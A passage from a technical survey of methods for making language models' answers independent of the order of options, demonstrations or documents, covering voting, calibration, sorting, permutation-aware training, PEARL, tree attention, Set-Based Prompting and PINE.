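A vote doesn't work well when the model has to rank a list, because two runs on 20 passages will rarely produce the same ranking. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, proposed permutation self-consistency for this case. The program shuffles the list several times, collects a ranking from each call, and returns the ranking with the least total disagreement with those collected. The disagreement between two rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. If three calls return ABC, ACB and BAC, then ABC has a total disagreement of 2 and each of the others has 3, so the program returns ABC.

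Tang and colleagues used 20 calls per list. When the models sorted ten sums by value, the rank correlation with the true order rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for GPT-4 and from 0.35 to 0.53 for Mistral-7B. On average, five calls gave about two-thirds of the improvement that 20 gave. The method also raised GPT-4's score for ranking 20 search results by relevance, from 73.2 to 76.9 on one test set and from 72.0 to 78.5 on another. It slightly lowered RankVicuna's scores on similar tests. That model had been trained on shuffled lists, so it probably had less position bias to remove.

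The group proved that the combined ranking approaches the true one as the number of calls grows. The proof assumes that each output puts some randomly chosen group of items in the right relative order and arranges the rest at random. A model that underrates one passage in every position breaks this assumption, and more shuffling would not correct the mistake.

### Calibration with an empty question

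Calibration tries to measure a model's preference for certain answers and remove it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) developed a version for prompts with demonstrations. They had found that GPT-3 tends to repeat answers that appear near the end of the prompt, so the order of the demonstrations shifts its predictions.

To estimate the shift, the program keeps the demonstrations but replaces the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" and "Negative" 50% each, but in one example GPT-3 gave them 61.8% and 38.2%. The program then divides the probabilities in every later prediction by these baselines. If a real review scores 60% positive and 40% negative, the results are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative.

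Zhao and colleagues averaged three inputs of this kind, so the method needs three extra calls per prompt, no matter how many reviews the model then classifies. It raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made results vary less between prompts.

However, "N/A" is not always free of content. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If both are "N/A", they match, which pushes the model towards "yes". The calibration then corrects for a bias that the model doesn't have on real inputs.

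Calibration did little against the attack on answer options. To calibrate, Zong and colleagues kept each question and replaced its options with "N/A". Llama2-7B's accuracy under attack fell from 6.17% to 5.24%, while Llama2-70B's rose from 33.16% to 35.77%. This correction can differ between questions, but it can't account for which wrong option is in which slot.

### PriDe

Zheng and colleagues designed a method called PriDe specifically for answer options. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the product of two factors:

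probability of letter ∝ preference for letter × belief in the option beside it

Suppose a model favours the letter A over B by 0.6 to 0.4, and the answer Paris over Rome by 0.7 to 0.3. With Paris in slot A, multiplying these preferences gives 0.42 for A and 0.12 for B, or probabilities of 78% and 22%. With Paris in slot B, it gives 0.18 and 0.28, or 39% and 61%. PriDe takes the geometric mean for each letter, √(0.78 × 0.39) = 0.55 for A and √(0.22 × 0.61) = 0.37 for B. Scaling these to add up to 1 recovers the letter preference of 0.6 to 0.4. The preference for Paris cancels because each answer has appeared once beside each letter.

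PriDe makes this estimate on about 5% of the questions, using all rotations, and averages the results. It then divides the predictions on all other questions by the average preference. With four options, this takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 calls per question.

PriDe corrects for a model's average letter preference, so, like any correction that ignores the question, it can't repair errors that depend on the question. If a model favours A by two to one on half of the questions and B by two to one on the other half, its average preference is even and PriDe changes nothing, although a letter preference affects every question. PriDe barely helped Llama2-7B against Zong and colleagues' attack, although it raised the model's accuracy in the original order from 40.91% to 42.60%. Even Vicuna-13B gained only 1.4 points under attack.

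PriDe also needs enough questions for a good estimate. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it widened the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 to 12.5 points across seven datasets. Most of the increase came from three small datasets with 60 to 151 options per question. In two of these, 5% of the data was only ten questions. The gap changed by less than a point on the other four.

### Abstaining when two orders disagree

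A program can ask the model each question in two orders and abstain if the answers differ, instead of choosing between them. Paruchuri and colleagues tested this on the two Gemini models in their 2026 audit of order sensitivity.

| Policy | Calls | Share of questions answered | Accuracy on those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One order | 1 | 100% | 0.629 |
| Two orders, abstain if they disagree | 2 | 79.7% | 0.648 |
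| Majority of three orders | 3 | 100% | 0.648 |
| Majority of six orders | 6 | 100% | 0.640 |

Paruchuri and colleagues recommend abstention as the improvement that takes the least computation. Abstention makes sense only if a person or a stronger system handles the refused questions, because accuracy falls to about 0.59 if refusals count as errors. (The two averages in the table multiply to 0.52, which need not match this figure because they cover 26 combinations of model, dataset and type of reordering.) The three-way vote needs one more call and reaches the same accuracy while answering every question, so it is the better choice for many applications.

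Checking only two orders also misses many unstable questions. On the text tasks, this check caught 47% to 80% of the questions whose answers changed across six orders.

The six-way vote improved accuracy less than the three-way vote, possibly by chance. Even choosing the best of the six orders for every question would have raised accuracy only to 0.674, so no vote could have helped these models much.

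### Changing the prompt

Paruchuri and colleagues also had the models restate the evidence in a standard form before answering. On a set of medical questions with text evidence, this cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's flip rate from 0.30 to 0.18. It did not help Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate rose from 0.26 to 0.30. On visual maths problems, neither model's flip rate changed. Each test had only 50 or 100 questions, so the one clear improvement amounts to 6 or 12 fewer flips.

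Combining methods by adding a step that reconciled several passes raised the flip rate on the medical questions from 0.18 to 0.29 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.40 for Gemini 3 Flash. Even on its own, restating the evidence does not guarantee a consistent answer, because the model reads the evidence in a particular order before restating it, and a different order can produce a different restatement.

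Simple instructions have also worked poorly. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them fairly, the imbalance between letters rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points. In Chen and colleagues' tests with lists of 2,000 texts, three models did worse overall with model-written instructions for the task.

### Sorting into a fixed order

The exact defence that needs the least computation is to sort the items by their content before building the prompt. For answer options, the program could sort the texts alphabetically, then attach the letters A to D, call the model once, and convert the chosen letter back into an option. Every incoming order produces the same prompt. *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets* (2021) points out that sorting makes the whole system permutation-invariant whatever model comes after it. The program must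 sort by the full text, or by a key that never ties for different items, otherwise the incoming order could decide the ties.

*Approximating invariant functions with the sorting trick is theoretically justified* (2024) describes both sorting and the full vote as averages over a set of orders, which contains one order for sorting and every order for the full vote. Liu and colleagues note that a set smaller than the full one also gives exact invariance if the program builds it from a standard listing of the options. A program could therefore sort four options and then vote over the four rotations of the sorted list. This takes 4 calls instead of 24, and an attacker cannot change which rotations are used by reordering the options.

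Liu and colleagues did not test sorting by itself, but their results suggest it would give about 38.7% accuracy on MMLU-Pro with one call, whatever the input order. This estimate assumes that the sorting key is unrelated to which orders lower the model's accuracy, so accuracy after sorting should be close to the average over all orders. Averaging over eight random orders gave a worst-case accuracy of only 32.6%.

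*Janossy Pooling* (2018), a paper on neural networks for sets, warns that sorting by one feature can lead to poor predictions when the task depends on another. Alphabetical order, for example, puts "10" before "2", which would break the numerical order that most exam questions with numbers use. Sorting numbers by value and dates by time would preserve the usual order. A good sorting key is harder to find for demonstrations. Li and colleagues stress that it is difficult to identify orders that work well in general, and in earlier tests the best orders for one model did not carry over to another.

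Sorting also lets an attacker who can edit an item change where it appears. A seller who knows that a shopping assistant sorts products by name can put "AA" in front of a product's name to move it to the top. Even without an attacker, a small edit can move an item a long way. *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (2024) measured the effect of such jumps in a different setting, where a small network recognised digits from unordered sets of points. Sorting the points from left to right raised accuracy from 25.5% to 85.6%, but averaging methods that avoid sudden jumps did even better.

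The program could hide the sorting rule by ordering items by a hash of their text and a secret key. The seller then couldn't predict where an edit would move the product. But each edit would give it a new random position, so a seller who could see the results would need about four attempts to reach a particular slot among four. A full vote doesn't have this weakness, because every item appears in every slot equally often. Sorting by hash would also give up any helpful order.

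### Consistency and correctness

All exactly invariant methods remove flips, but they can have very different effects on accuracy. The table compares sorting with a full vote for three hypothetical models answering four-option questions, assuming that the sorting key is unrelated to which orders are hard for the model.

| Answers across the 24 orders | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | After sorting | After a full vote |
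|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right in 18 orders on every question | 75% | 0% | About 75% | 100% |
| Right in 6 orders on every question, with the same wrong answer in the other 18 | 25% | 0% | About 25% | 0% |
| Right in all orders on half of the questions and in none on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Sorting protects a model's existing average accuracy. Voting is better than sorting if the model is usually right, and worse if it usually makes the same mistake. A developer can test a sample of questions with known answers in several orders to see which applies.

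## Training models on reordered inputs

Training on reordered examples can reduce a model's sensitivity to order, whereas voting and sorting work around it. The trained model then needs only one call per question. However, the developer must have access to the model's weights, and the training doesn't guarantee the same answer under an order that nobody tested.

### Three objectives

Training adjusts a model's weights θ to lower a loss ℓ, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Let xₙ be one of N training inputs, yₙ its correct answer, π(xₙ) the same input with its items in order π, and Π the set of all orders.

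ordinary loss: (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)

average over orders: (1/N) Σₙ (1/|Π|) Σ_π ℓ(θ; π(xₙ), yₙ)

worst order: (1/N) Σₙ max_π ℓ(θ; π(xₙ), yₙ)

The ordinary loss uses only the order in which each example is stored. The average loss over orders can be approximated by drawing a new random order each time an example is used. Minimising the worst-order loss is a form of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the expected loss under whichever distribution in a chosen set makes it highest. Here the set contains every probability distribution over the orders.

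The objectives can favour different models. Suppose two models answer a question with two options.

| | Probability of the correct answer, stored order | Same, options swapped | Ordinary loss | Average loss | Worst-order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Model B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Model A has lower ordinary and average losses, but only model B is right in both orders. A worst-order loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means that the model picks the correct option in every order, because that option then has more than half the probability. This loss is easy to compute for four options but impossible to compute for 64 demonstrations.

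### Fine-tuning on every order of the options

Zong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on the training questions of two benchmarks, once in the usual way and once with every order of each question's options. Both runs made one pass through the data and used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. Each cell shows accuracy with the options in their original order, then under the attack that tries every order.

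| Training | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA (medical exams) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.04% → 7.98% | 37.96% → 1.60% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.42% → 15.02% | 45.03% → 14.38% |
| Fine-tuning on permuted options | 67.64% → 47.73% | 46.78% → 26.07% |

Training with permuted options helped far more than ordinary fine-tuning, but the attack still caused the model to answer incorrectly on about three in ten of the ARC-Challenge questions it had got right in the original order. The model was trained on questions from the same benchmark, so these results don't show that the robustness carries over to other tasks.

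Some of the gain on ARC-Challenge probably comes from extra training. Using all 24 orders multiplies the number of training examples by 24, and this benchmark has only about 1,100 training questions, so ordinary fine-tuning was very short. That would explain why accuracy rose by 16 points even in the original order. MedMCQA is a cleaner test because it has over 150,000 training questions. Permuting its options raised accuracy in the original order by less than 2 points and worst-case accuracy by 12 points. A run that repeated the original order 24 times would separate the effect of extra training from the effect of permutation on ARC-Challenge.

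### Order sensitivity in decision models

A control of this kind exists for decision models such as Jev, which choose from a list of options in one step without writing text. Companies use these models to route documents, handle support requests or choose an agent's next tool. Other software often acts on the choice with no human review.

In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues first tested ten existing models: eight open ones with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, Jev, and OpenAI's Decisions API. They presented each question's K options in K orders, so that every option appeared once in every position. On MMLU-Pro, the models' worst-case accuracy was 14% to 64% lower than their average accuracy. Jev fell from 81.3% to 69.8%, and OpenAI's model fell from 56.2% to 35.1%.

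The losses grew with the number of options. When OpenAI's model classified requests to a voice assistant, it kept 98% of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44% with 151. Part of this decline comes from the test, which used as many orders as there were options. With 151 options, two orders picked at random gave different answers only 13.5% of the time.

Errors also accumulate when a task takes several decisions. On web-browsing tasks, the worst-case success rate of the open model Mammoth 27B was 89% of its average after one step and 54% after five. If each step independently kept 89%, five steps would keep about 56%, which is close to the measured figure.

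Liu and colleagues then trained their own decision models from the open model Qwen3-1.7B on 891,107 questions. They varied the number of passes through the data and whether they randomly reshuffled the options for each pass. The first two columns of results are averages over seven datasets, and the last covers the three datasets that contributed no training questions.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Average accuracy, unfamiliar datasets |
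|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 67.9% | 57.5% | 59.5% |
| Two passes, new orders | 68.6% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| Four passes, new orders | 67.7% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Four passes, same orders | 67.1% | 53.0% | 56.9% |

Training with new orders narrowed the gap between average and worst-case accuracy from 10.4 points to 9.8 after two passes and to 9.5 after four, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell. Liu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training reduces order sensitivity only slightly.

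In the control, four passes with the same orders widened the gap to 14.2 points. With the same amount of training, new orders made the gap a third smaller than in the control. The control lost just as much accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, which suggests that repetition rather than reordering caused that loss.

The one-pass model had also trained on random orders, because the researchers shuffled each question's options once before training. Its training objective was therefore the average loss over orders, estimated from one order per question. The model's 10-point gap shows how much order sensitivity can remain after training on that objective with a large dataset.

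Training on reordered copies can make a model more consistent but less accurate. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, fine-tuned two small models on eight orders of each example. They measured consistency as the share of eight test orders that produced the most common answer. When Llama-3.2-3B answered questions from retrieved documents, its consistency rose from 81.2% to 86.5%, but its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 56.3%. On school maths problems, consistency rose by 2 points and accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.4%. Repeating the same examples may also have caused part of the drop in accuracy.

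### PEARL: training against hard orders

*PEARL* aims at the worst order instead of the average. Chen and colleagues train the language model together with the P-Net, the small network that proposes damaging orders of the demonstrations. The two have opposite goals:

min over θ, max over φ: L − βH

Here θ stands for the language model's weights and φ for the P-Net's. L is the language model's loss on the reordered prompts, and βH is the entropy penalty on blended orders. Training repeats these steps:

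1. Take an example with its demonstrations, question and reference answer.
2. Let the P-Net propose an order, and compute the language model's loss on the reordered prompt.
3. Adjust the P-Net to increase L − βH, and repeat from step 1 a fixed number of times.
4. Adjust the language model to lower its loss under the proposed order.

After training, the developer discards the P-Net, so the finished model costs no more to run than before.

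*PEARL*'s formal objective uses a single worst distribution of orders for the whole dataset. The P-Net instead selects an order for each example, which is more demanding and corresponds to the worst-order loss defined above.

Chen and colleagues trained on 13 of 17 tasks from a public collection of language tasks, using 150 examples each (1,950 in total), and tested on the other four, using 100 examples each. Training Llama3-8B took 246 steps on a single Nvidia A40 chip. The table shows scores on the four test tasks with four demonstrations, few enough for the researchers to test all 24 orders.

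| Training method | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Random order at each step | 57.7 | 31.8 |
| Loss averaged over several versions of each prompt | 56.0 | 32.4 |
| InfoAC, which gives earlier tokens information from later ones | 58.6 | 33.0 |
| *PEARL* | 63.1 | 39.6 |

Training on random orders lowered the average score and barely raised the worst-case score, much as in the tests on decision models. *PEARL* raised the worst-case score by 9 points and the average by 3.4. Chen and colleagues suggest that a strong model learns more from hard orders than from random ones, because the model's training loss stops falling within one pass through the data.

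The worst-case score, averaged over the four tasks, also rose by 6 to 12 points for Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and two Llama 2 models with four demonstrations. The gains were uneven across tasks. On the dialogue task, Gemma-7B's average score fell from 71.4 to 60.7, and its worst-case score fell slightly. Each task had only 100 examples, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

A large gap remains between *PEARL*'s average and worst-case scores. It is 23.5 points with four demonstrations, compared with 29.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. With 64 demonstrations, *PEARL* scores 70.4 on average and 28.2 in the worst case found. Scoring by word overlap probably exaggerates these gaps.

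The method did much better on a toy problem. Chen and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch to infer a linear function from example points. With five points, ordinary training gave an average error of 1.28 and a worst-case error of 5.03. *PEARL* cut these to 0.87 and 1.33. The test used new functions of the same kind as the 40,000 in the training data, so generalising to them was probably far easier than generalising from 13 language tasks to different ones.

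Chen and colleagues say that distributionally robust optimisation provides performance guarantees. Such a guarantee would require the true worst order for every example, which the P-Net only approximates. Even with the true worst order, a low loss on the training data would not bound the loss on a new prompt. A user who needs certainty about one prompt still has to test all of its orders.

### Rewarding consistent answers

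Reinforcement learning offers another way to train for stability. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Chu and colleagues ask for one answer to each of several orders of a question and give a reward R of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then weights each answer by

α(R_group − b) + (1 − α)(R − R_group)

where R_group is the share of right answers for that question, b is the average share over all questions in the batch, and α sets the balance. The α term favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the other term favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. A question that the model always gets wrong has a low R_group, so consistent errors earn nothing.

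A high α can make training reinforce wrong answers. If the model is right in six of eight orders, R_group is 0.75. With b at 0.5 and α at 0.8, a right answer then gets a weight of 0.25 and a wrong one gets 0.05, so training makes the wrong answer slightly more likely. In the simplest form of this training, such effects cancel out over many batches, because an answer can't affect the rewards of the others in its group, and the net effect is a push towards higher average accuracy. Chu and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and stability on document-based questions, maths and classification. Higher accuracy could itself explain part of the gain in stability.

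Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, directly reward a model for choosing the same answer when the options are reordered. They present each four-option question in five orders, the four rotations and the reversed list. An answer earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and then gains λ if it matches the most common choice across the five orders or loses λ if it doesn't. With λ at 0.5, a wrong answer that matches the majority scores −0.5 and a right answer that differs from it scores 0.5. With λ above 1, the wrong answer would score higher.

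They report less bias towards positions and labels on seven benchmarks, with little loss of accuracy. For four-option questions, they tested all 24 orders, but their combined measure only requires the model's most common answer to be right. A model can meet that requirement and still answer wrongly in several orders, so the measure does not give worst-case accuracy.

### Why a causal model can't put a list back in order

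Alur, Hays and colleagues prove in *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) that a simplified causal transformer cannot internally restore shuffled input to a standard order, even when the input includes a description of the shuffle. Restoring the order could make a model robust in the same way as a program that sorts the options before building the prompt.

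The first d of the 2d input tokens describe the permutation, and the other d are the items of the shuffled list. The model has any number of causal attention layers, a distinct marker for each position, and no feed-forward layers. It succeeds if the items appear in their original order at d consecutive positions in its internal vectors. The theorem states that for any weights and any permutation that moves at least one item, there is a list the model fails to restore. Because this holds for any weights, more training data would not help.

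The causal mask prevents the model from restoring the shuffled list. Suppose the original list is A, B and the shuffled list is B, A. Tokens 1 and 2 describe the swap, token 3 is B and token 4 is A. To restore the list, A must come immediately before B, so it has to appear at position 3 or earlier. But A enters at position 4, and the mask prevents earlier positions from drawing on it. The same problem arises for lists of any length, because every shuffle moves some item later than its original place. Feed-forward steps would not remove the problem, because they process each token separately.

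Alur and colleagues add that the result also holds when the list comes before the description, but this seems true only in a weaker form. With the list first, fixed weights could undo one particular shuffle by copying each item to the right later position. No fixed weights could undo every shuffle of three or more items, because the position that must hold the first item comes before most of the description.

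Either of two changes makes the task possible with only two attention layers. One is to remove the causal mask. The first layer then pairs each shuffled item with the part of the description that gives its original position, and the second layer copies the item to that position. The other is to keep the mask and add d blank tokens after the list. These tokens can attend to the whole input, so the model can output the restored list at their positions.

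Alur and colleagues also trained two-layer models on random lists of ten items. With the mask, the squared error stayed at about 2.5, the level of random guessing. Without it, the error fell to 0.00015. The experiment did not include the blank tokens.

The theorem does not show that causal models must give order-dependent answers. Restoring the original order is sufficient for a stable answer, as Alur and colleagues say, but not necessary, since a model can add up a list of numbers without sorting them. A chatbot also writes its answer after the input, where every token can attend to the full list, much like the blank tokens. Alur and colleagues conjecture that this extra space is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps models reason. The theorem is therefore compatible with *PEARL*'s gains and doesn't explain the gap that remains.

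### Training with options hidden from one another

Liu and colleagues made their decision model exactly order-invariant by changing what it can attend to during training. Their version of the method, called tree attention, lets each option's tokens attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. All options start at the same position number. A final token attends to everything and produces the probabilities.

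This model averaged 67.9% across the seven datasets, the same as the ordinary one-pass model, and its worst-case accuracy was also 67.9%. On the three unfamiliar datasets it scored 59.0%, compared with 59.5% for the ordinary model. A larger version with 4 billion parameters reached 74.3%. An open model of similar size, d3-mini, averaged 78.9% but fell to 72.7% in the worst case.

Each training step took about 20% longer. In use, the median response time rose from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds on MMLU-Pro and from 413 to 598 milliseconds on long documents. The method needs only one call, whereas the exactly invariant shortlist method needs about ten on MMLU-Pro.

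A model that processed each option without access to the question or the other options did much worse, with an average accuracy of 60.5%. On questions with a negation, such as which item does not belong to a group, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. It tended to pick a typical member of the group, such as X-rays when asked which was not an electromagnetic wave.

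With tree attention, rounding can still occasionally change a model's answer when the input is reordered. The smaller model gave different answers for at most 0.06% of pairs of orders in a 16-bit number format, and for none in a 32-bit format. The comparison covers only one family of base models and one training recipe. The method needs a standard attention mask, so models that use other kinds of attention would need their own version. When Liu and colleagues applied tree attention to the ordinary model without retraining it, average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, to 66.8%.

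## Removing order information from an already trained model

In 2024, McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Set-Based Prompting, which modifies general-purpose language models in nearly the same way as tree attention. Without changing the weights, it alters the two things that carry order, the position numbers and the attention mask, for the parts of a prompt that a developer marks as a set.

### Seven words, five position numbers

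McIlroy-Young and colleagues illustrate the method with the prompt "the aptly quick light reddy brown fox", treating each word as one token. The set has two items, "aptly quick" and "light reddy brown". Both items start at position 2, so the position numbers are 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the mask below, a 1 means the word in that row can attend to the word in that column.

| Word | Position number | the | aptly | quick | light | reddy | brown | fox |
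|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| aptly | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| quick | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| light | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| reddy | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| brown | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fox | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One item in a seven-word prompt contains the words "aptly" and "quick", and another contains "light", "reddy" and "brown". Ordinarily, the words would be numbered 1 to 7 and each could read everything before it. Set-Based Prompting starts both items at the same position number and changes six 1s in the attention mask to 0s, so that "light", "reddy" and "brown" can't read "aptly" or "quick". The words of each item then get exactly the vectors they would get if the other item were missing.

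The word "fox" can attend to both items. Its position number is one higher than the highest in the set, which puts it next to "brown" but two positions away from "quick". A short item therefore ends slightly further from the text that follows than a long one, whatever their order.

### The proof

One rule produces the whole mask: token i can read token j if j's position number is no higher than i's and the two tokens are not in different items. Neither part of the rule depends on which item the prompt lists first. Suppose the prompt now lists "light reddy brown" before "aptly quick". There are three cases to check:

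- A token before the set, such as "the", can't read any item, so their order can't affect it.
- A token inside the set, such as "reddy", reads "the" at position 1, "light" at position 2 and itself at position 3, just as before.
- A token after the set, such as "fox", reads the same words with the same position numbers, so its attention sum is the same in either order.

Every word therefore leaves the first attention layer with the same vector under both orders. The feed-forward step preserves this equality, so it holds through the last layer. Tokens the model generates get position numbers 6, 7 and so on, and can attend to the entire prompt. The model's probabilities are guaranteed to be the same under both orders, but words sampled from them can differ.

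This proof would work with shared position numbers alone, without the extra blocking, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues define even the basic mask by position number. Under that mask, "quick" at position 3 could attend to "light" and "reddy" but not to "brown", whichever order the items came in. But ordinary software builds the mask from the order in which the tokens are stored, so shared numbers alone would still let later items attend to earlier ones.

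The extra blocking is meant to protect accuracy. Without it, if three items all start at position 2, the first token of each item would attend to three tokens numbered 2, including itself, which never happens in training. With the blocking, tokens inside the set attend to a sequence with no repeated numbers, and only the tokens after the set attend to duplicates.

An ablation on 20 MMLU subjects changed the position numbers and the attention mask separately. Changing the mask reduced the difference between two orders much more than changing the numbers, which suggests that attention between options causes much of the order effect in these models. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also cite this test as evidence that accuracy suffers without the extra blocking. But results with shared numbers still varied with order, so that version must have used the ordinary mask, not the one in the proof. It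 is plausible that blocking helps accuracy, but this ablation does not test that directly.

### Accuracy against ordinary orders

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions. They removed the letters from the options, put each one in quotation marks, and took the option with the most probable text as the answer. Numbering the options raised accuracy but removed the guarantee that their order would not affect the answer, since a number shows an option's position.

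Each model was run on CommonsenseQA with the answer options in normal and reversed order. The range in the table runs from the share of questions answered correctly in both orders to the share answered correctly in at least one. For five models, the order-free score on MMLU was also compared with the model's accuracy under each of the 24 possible orders of the options.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, range over two orders | MMLU, accuracy under 24 orders |
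|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and 13B, base and chat versions | Within the range | Within or above the middle half |
| Llama 3 8B | Within the range | Level with the worst order |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Outside the range | Not tested |
| GPT-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct | Within the range | Not tested |

A model can lose substantial accuracy and still stay within the range over two orders. Suppose it answers 40% of the questions correctly in both orders and another 20% in only one. Its average accuracy is 50%, but an order-free score of 41% would still be within the range. The comparison with 24 orders is stricter because each of those scores is an average over the whole test. By that measure, the Llama 2 models lost little or no accuracy, while Llama 3 8B did no better than under its least favourable order.

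The method worked better on demonstrations. In a test with four labelled statements about finance, one label appeared three times and the other appeared once, either first or last. Treating the four statements as a set often gave higher accuracy than using whichever of the two orders was better for each question.

With ten documents, one of which contained the answer, accuracy was highest when the documents were split into a few groups and the model treated the groups as an unordered set. Documents within a group kept their order, and their tokens could attend to earlier documents in the group. This improves accuracy but weakens the protection, because the guarantee then covers only swaps of whole groups.

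McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons why accuracy can fall under Set-Based Prompting: the model does less computation, tokens inside the set have less information, and tokens after the set receive inputs unlike those in the training data. The Llama 3 results are consistent with the third reason. The Instruct version normally beats the base model, but the two scored almost the same under Set-Based Prompting, perhaps because the unfamiliar format cancelled the benefit of instruction tuning. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) also supports this explanation, because fine-tuning on inputs in this format recovered the lost accuracy.

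### What is lost when items can't read one another

Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022) had already combined shared position numbers with blocked attention in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, but their aim was to fit more text into models that could handle only a few thousand tokens. They split the text into windows, reused the same position numbers in each, and let only the final question attend to all of them. Set-Based Prompting also lets models handle longer inputs. Llama 2 7B produced garbled text when given a 6,018-token article in the usual way, but summarised it correctly when given its sections as a set.

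Blocked attention hurts most when one passage is needed to interpret another. Ratner and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require two documents. Some questions compare two things, such as how many teams each of two basketball players has played for, and the model can find each number separately. Other questions require a fact from one document to find the answer in the other. To answer when the singer of Radiohead was born, for example, the model needs one document to identify the singer as Thom Yorke and another to find his date of birth, and the second may not mention the band.

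| Model | Question type | Documents in sequence | Documents in parallel windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1, 7.5B | Comparison | 15.3% | 21.5% |
| Jurassic-1, 7.5B | Bridge | 21.6% | 16.5% |
| Jurassic-1, 17B | Comparison | 20.9% | 28.7% |
| Jurassic-1, 17B | Bridge | 27.1% | 24.0% |

Tokens after the windows can still combine the two facts, which is probably why the bridge scores fell by only a few points. But by then the model has already processed the text about Yorke without the information that he is relevant.

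For classification, parallel context windows seem to act much like separate prompts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows*, gave the model each window's demonstrations in a separate prompt and combined the predictions in a weighted sum. With LLaMA 7B, this method scored within 0.3 points of parallel windows on 10 of 11 datasets and 11 points higher on the other.

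Yang and colleagues also found that windows can damage step-by-step reasoning. They gave the models worked examples and asked HotpotQA questions without supplying any documents. With six examples, LLaMA 7B scored 20.1% when the examples were in sequence and 16.3% when they were split over three windows. With three examples, putting each in its own window lowered the score from 18.6% to 0.7%. Reasoning errors, such as misreading the question, made up 34% of the mistakes with windows and 16% without.

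These examples didn't refer to one another, so a lack of comparison between them can't easily explain the collapse. Yang and colleagues suspect that the repeated position numbers confuse the model, which would be the same problem that the tokens after the set face in Set-Based Prompting.

### PINE: documents that can read one another

*Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes PINE (position-invariant inference), a method that removes information about the order of documents. Each token can attend to every token in the other documents, but only to earlier tokens in its own. A "document" can be any item in a set, such as one of two answers the model has to judge.

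If documents can read one another, they need different position numbers, and those numbers can't come from the prompt's order. PINE derives them from the model's own attention:

1. It computes the attention weights between tokens without any positional encoding.
2. For each pair of documents, it adds up the weights that the tokens of the reading document give to the tokens of the other, and divides by the other document's length. Without the division, long documents would score higher just for having more tokens.
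3. It places the reading document last and sorts the others by this importance score, with the most important one closest.
4. It computes attention again with the new position numbers.

In symbols, if aᵢⱼ is the weight from step 1 and |D₂| is the number of tokens in D₂, then

importance of D₂ to D₁ = (1/|D₂|) Σ aᵢⱼ, for all i in D₁ and j in D₂

The reading document comes last because the model learned from text in which a token reads only what comes before it. Suppose a prompt has one instruction token and three documents of two tokens each. The position numbers could then be as follows:

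| What is reading | Importance scores | Instruction | D₁ | D₂ | D₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | D₂ above D₃ | 1 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 |
| D₂ | D₃ above D₁ | 1 | 2, 3 | 6, 7 | 4, 5 |
| The next token, at position 8 | D₃ above D₁ above D₂ | 1 | 4, 5 | 2, 3 | 6, 7 |

So the same document has several sets of position numbers at once. The numbers can also differ between layers and attention heads, because each head computes its own importance scores.

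The proof again goes layer by layer. The first layer starts from embeddings, which don't depend on the order of the documents. PINE computes importance scores from these embeddings alone and uses the scores to assign new position numbers, so the layer's output doesn't depend on the order either. The next layer starts from that output, so the same argument applies to each later layer. The proof requires PINE in every layer and every head.

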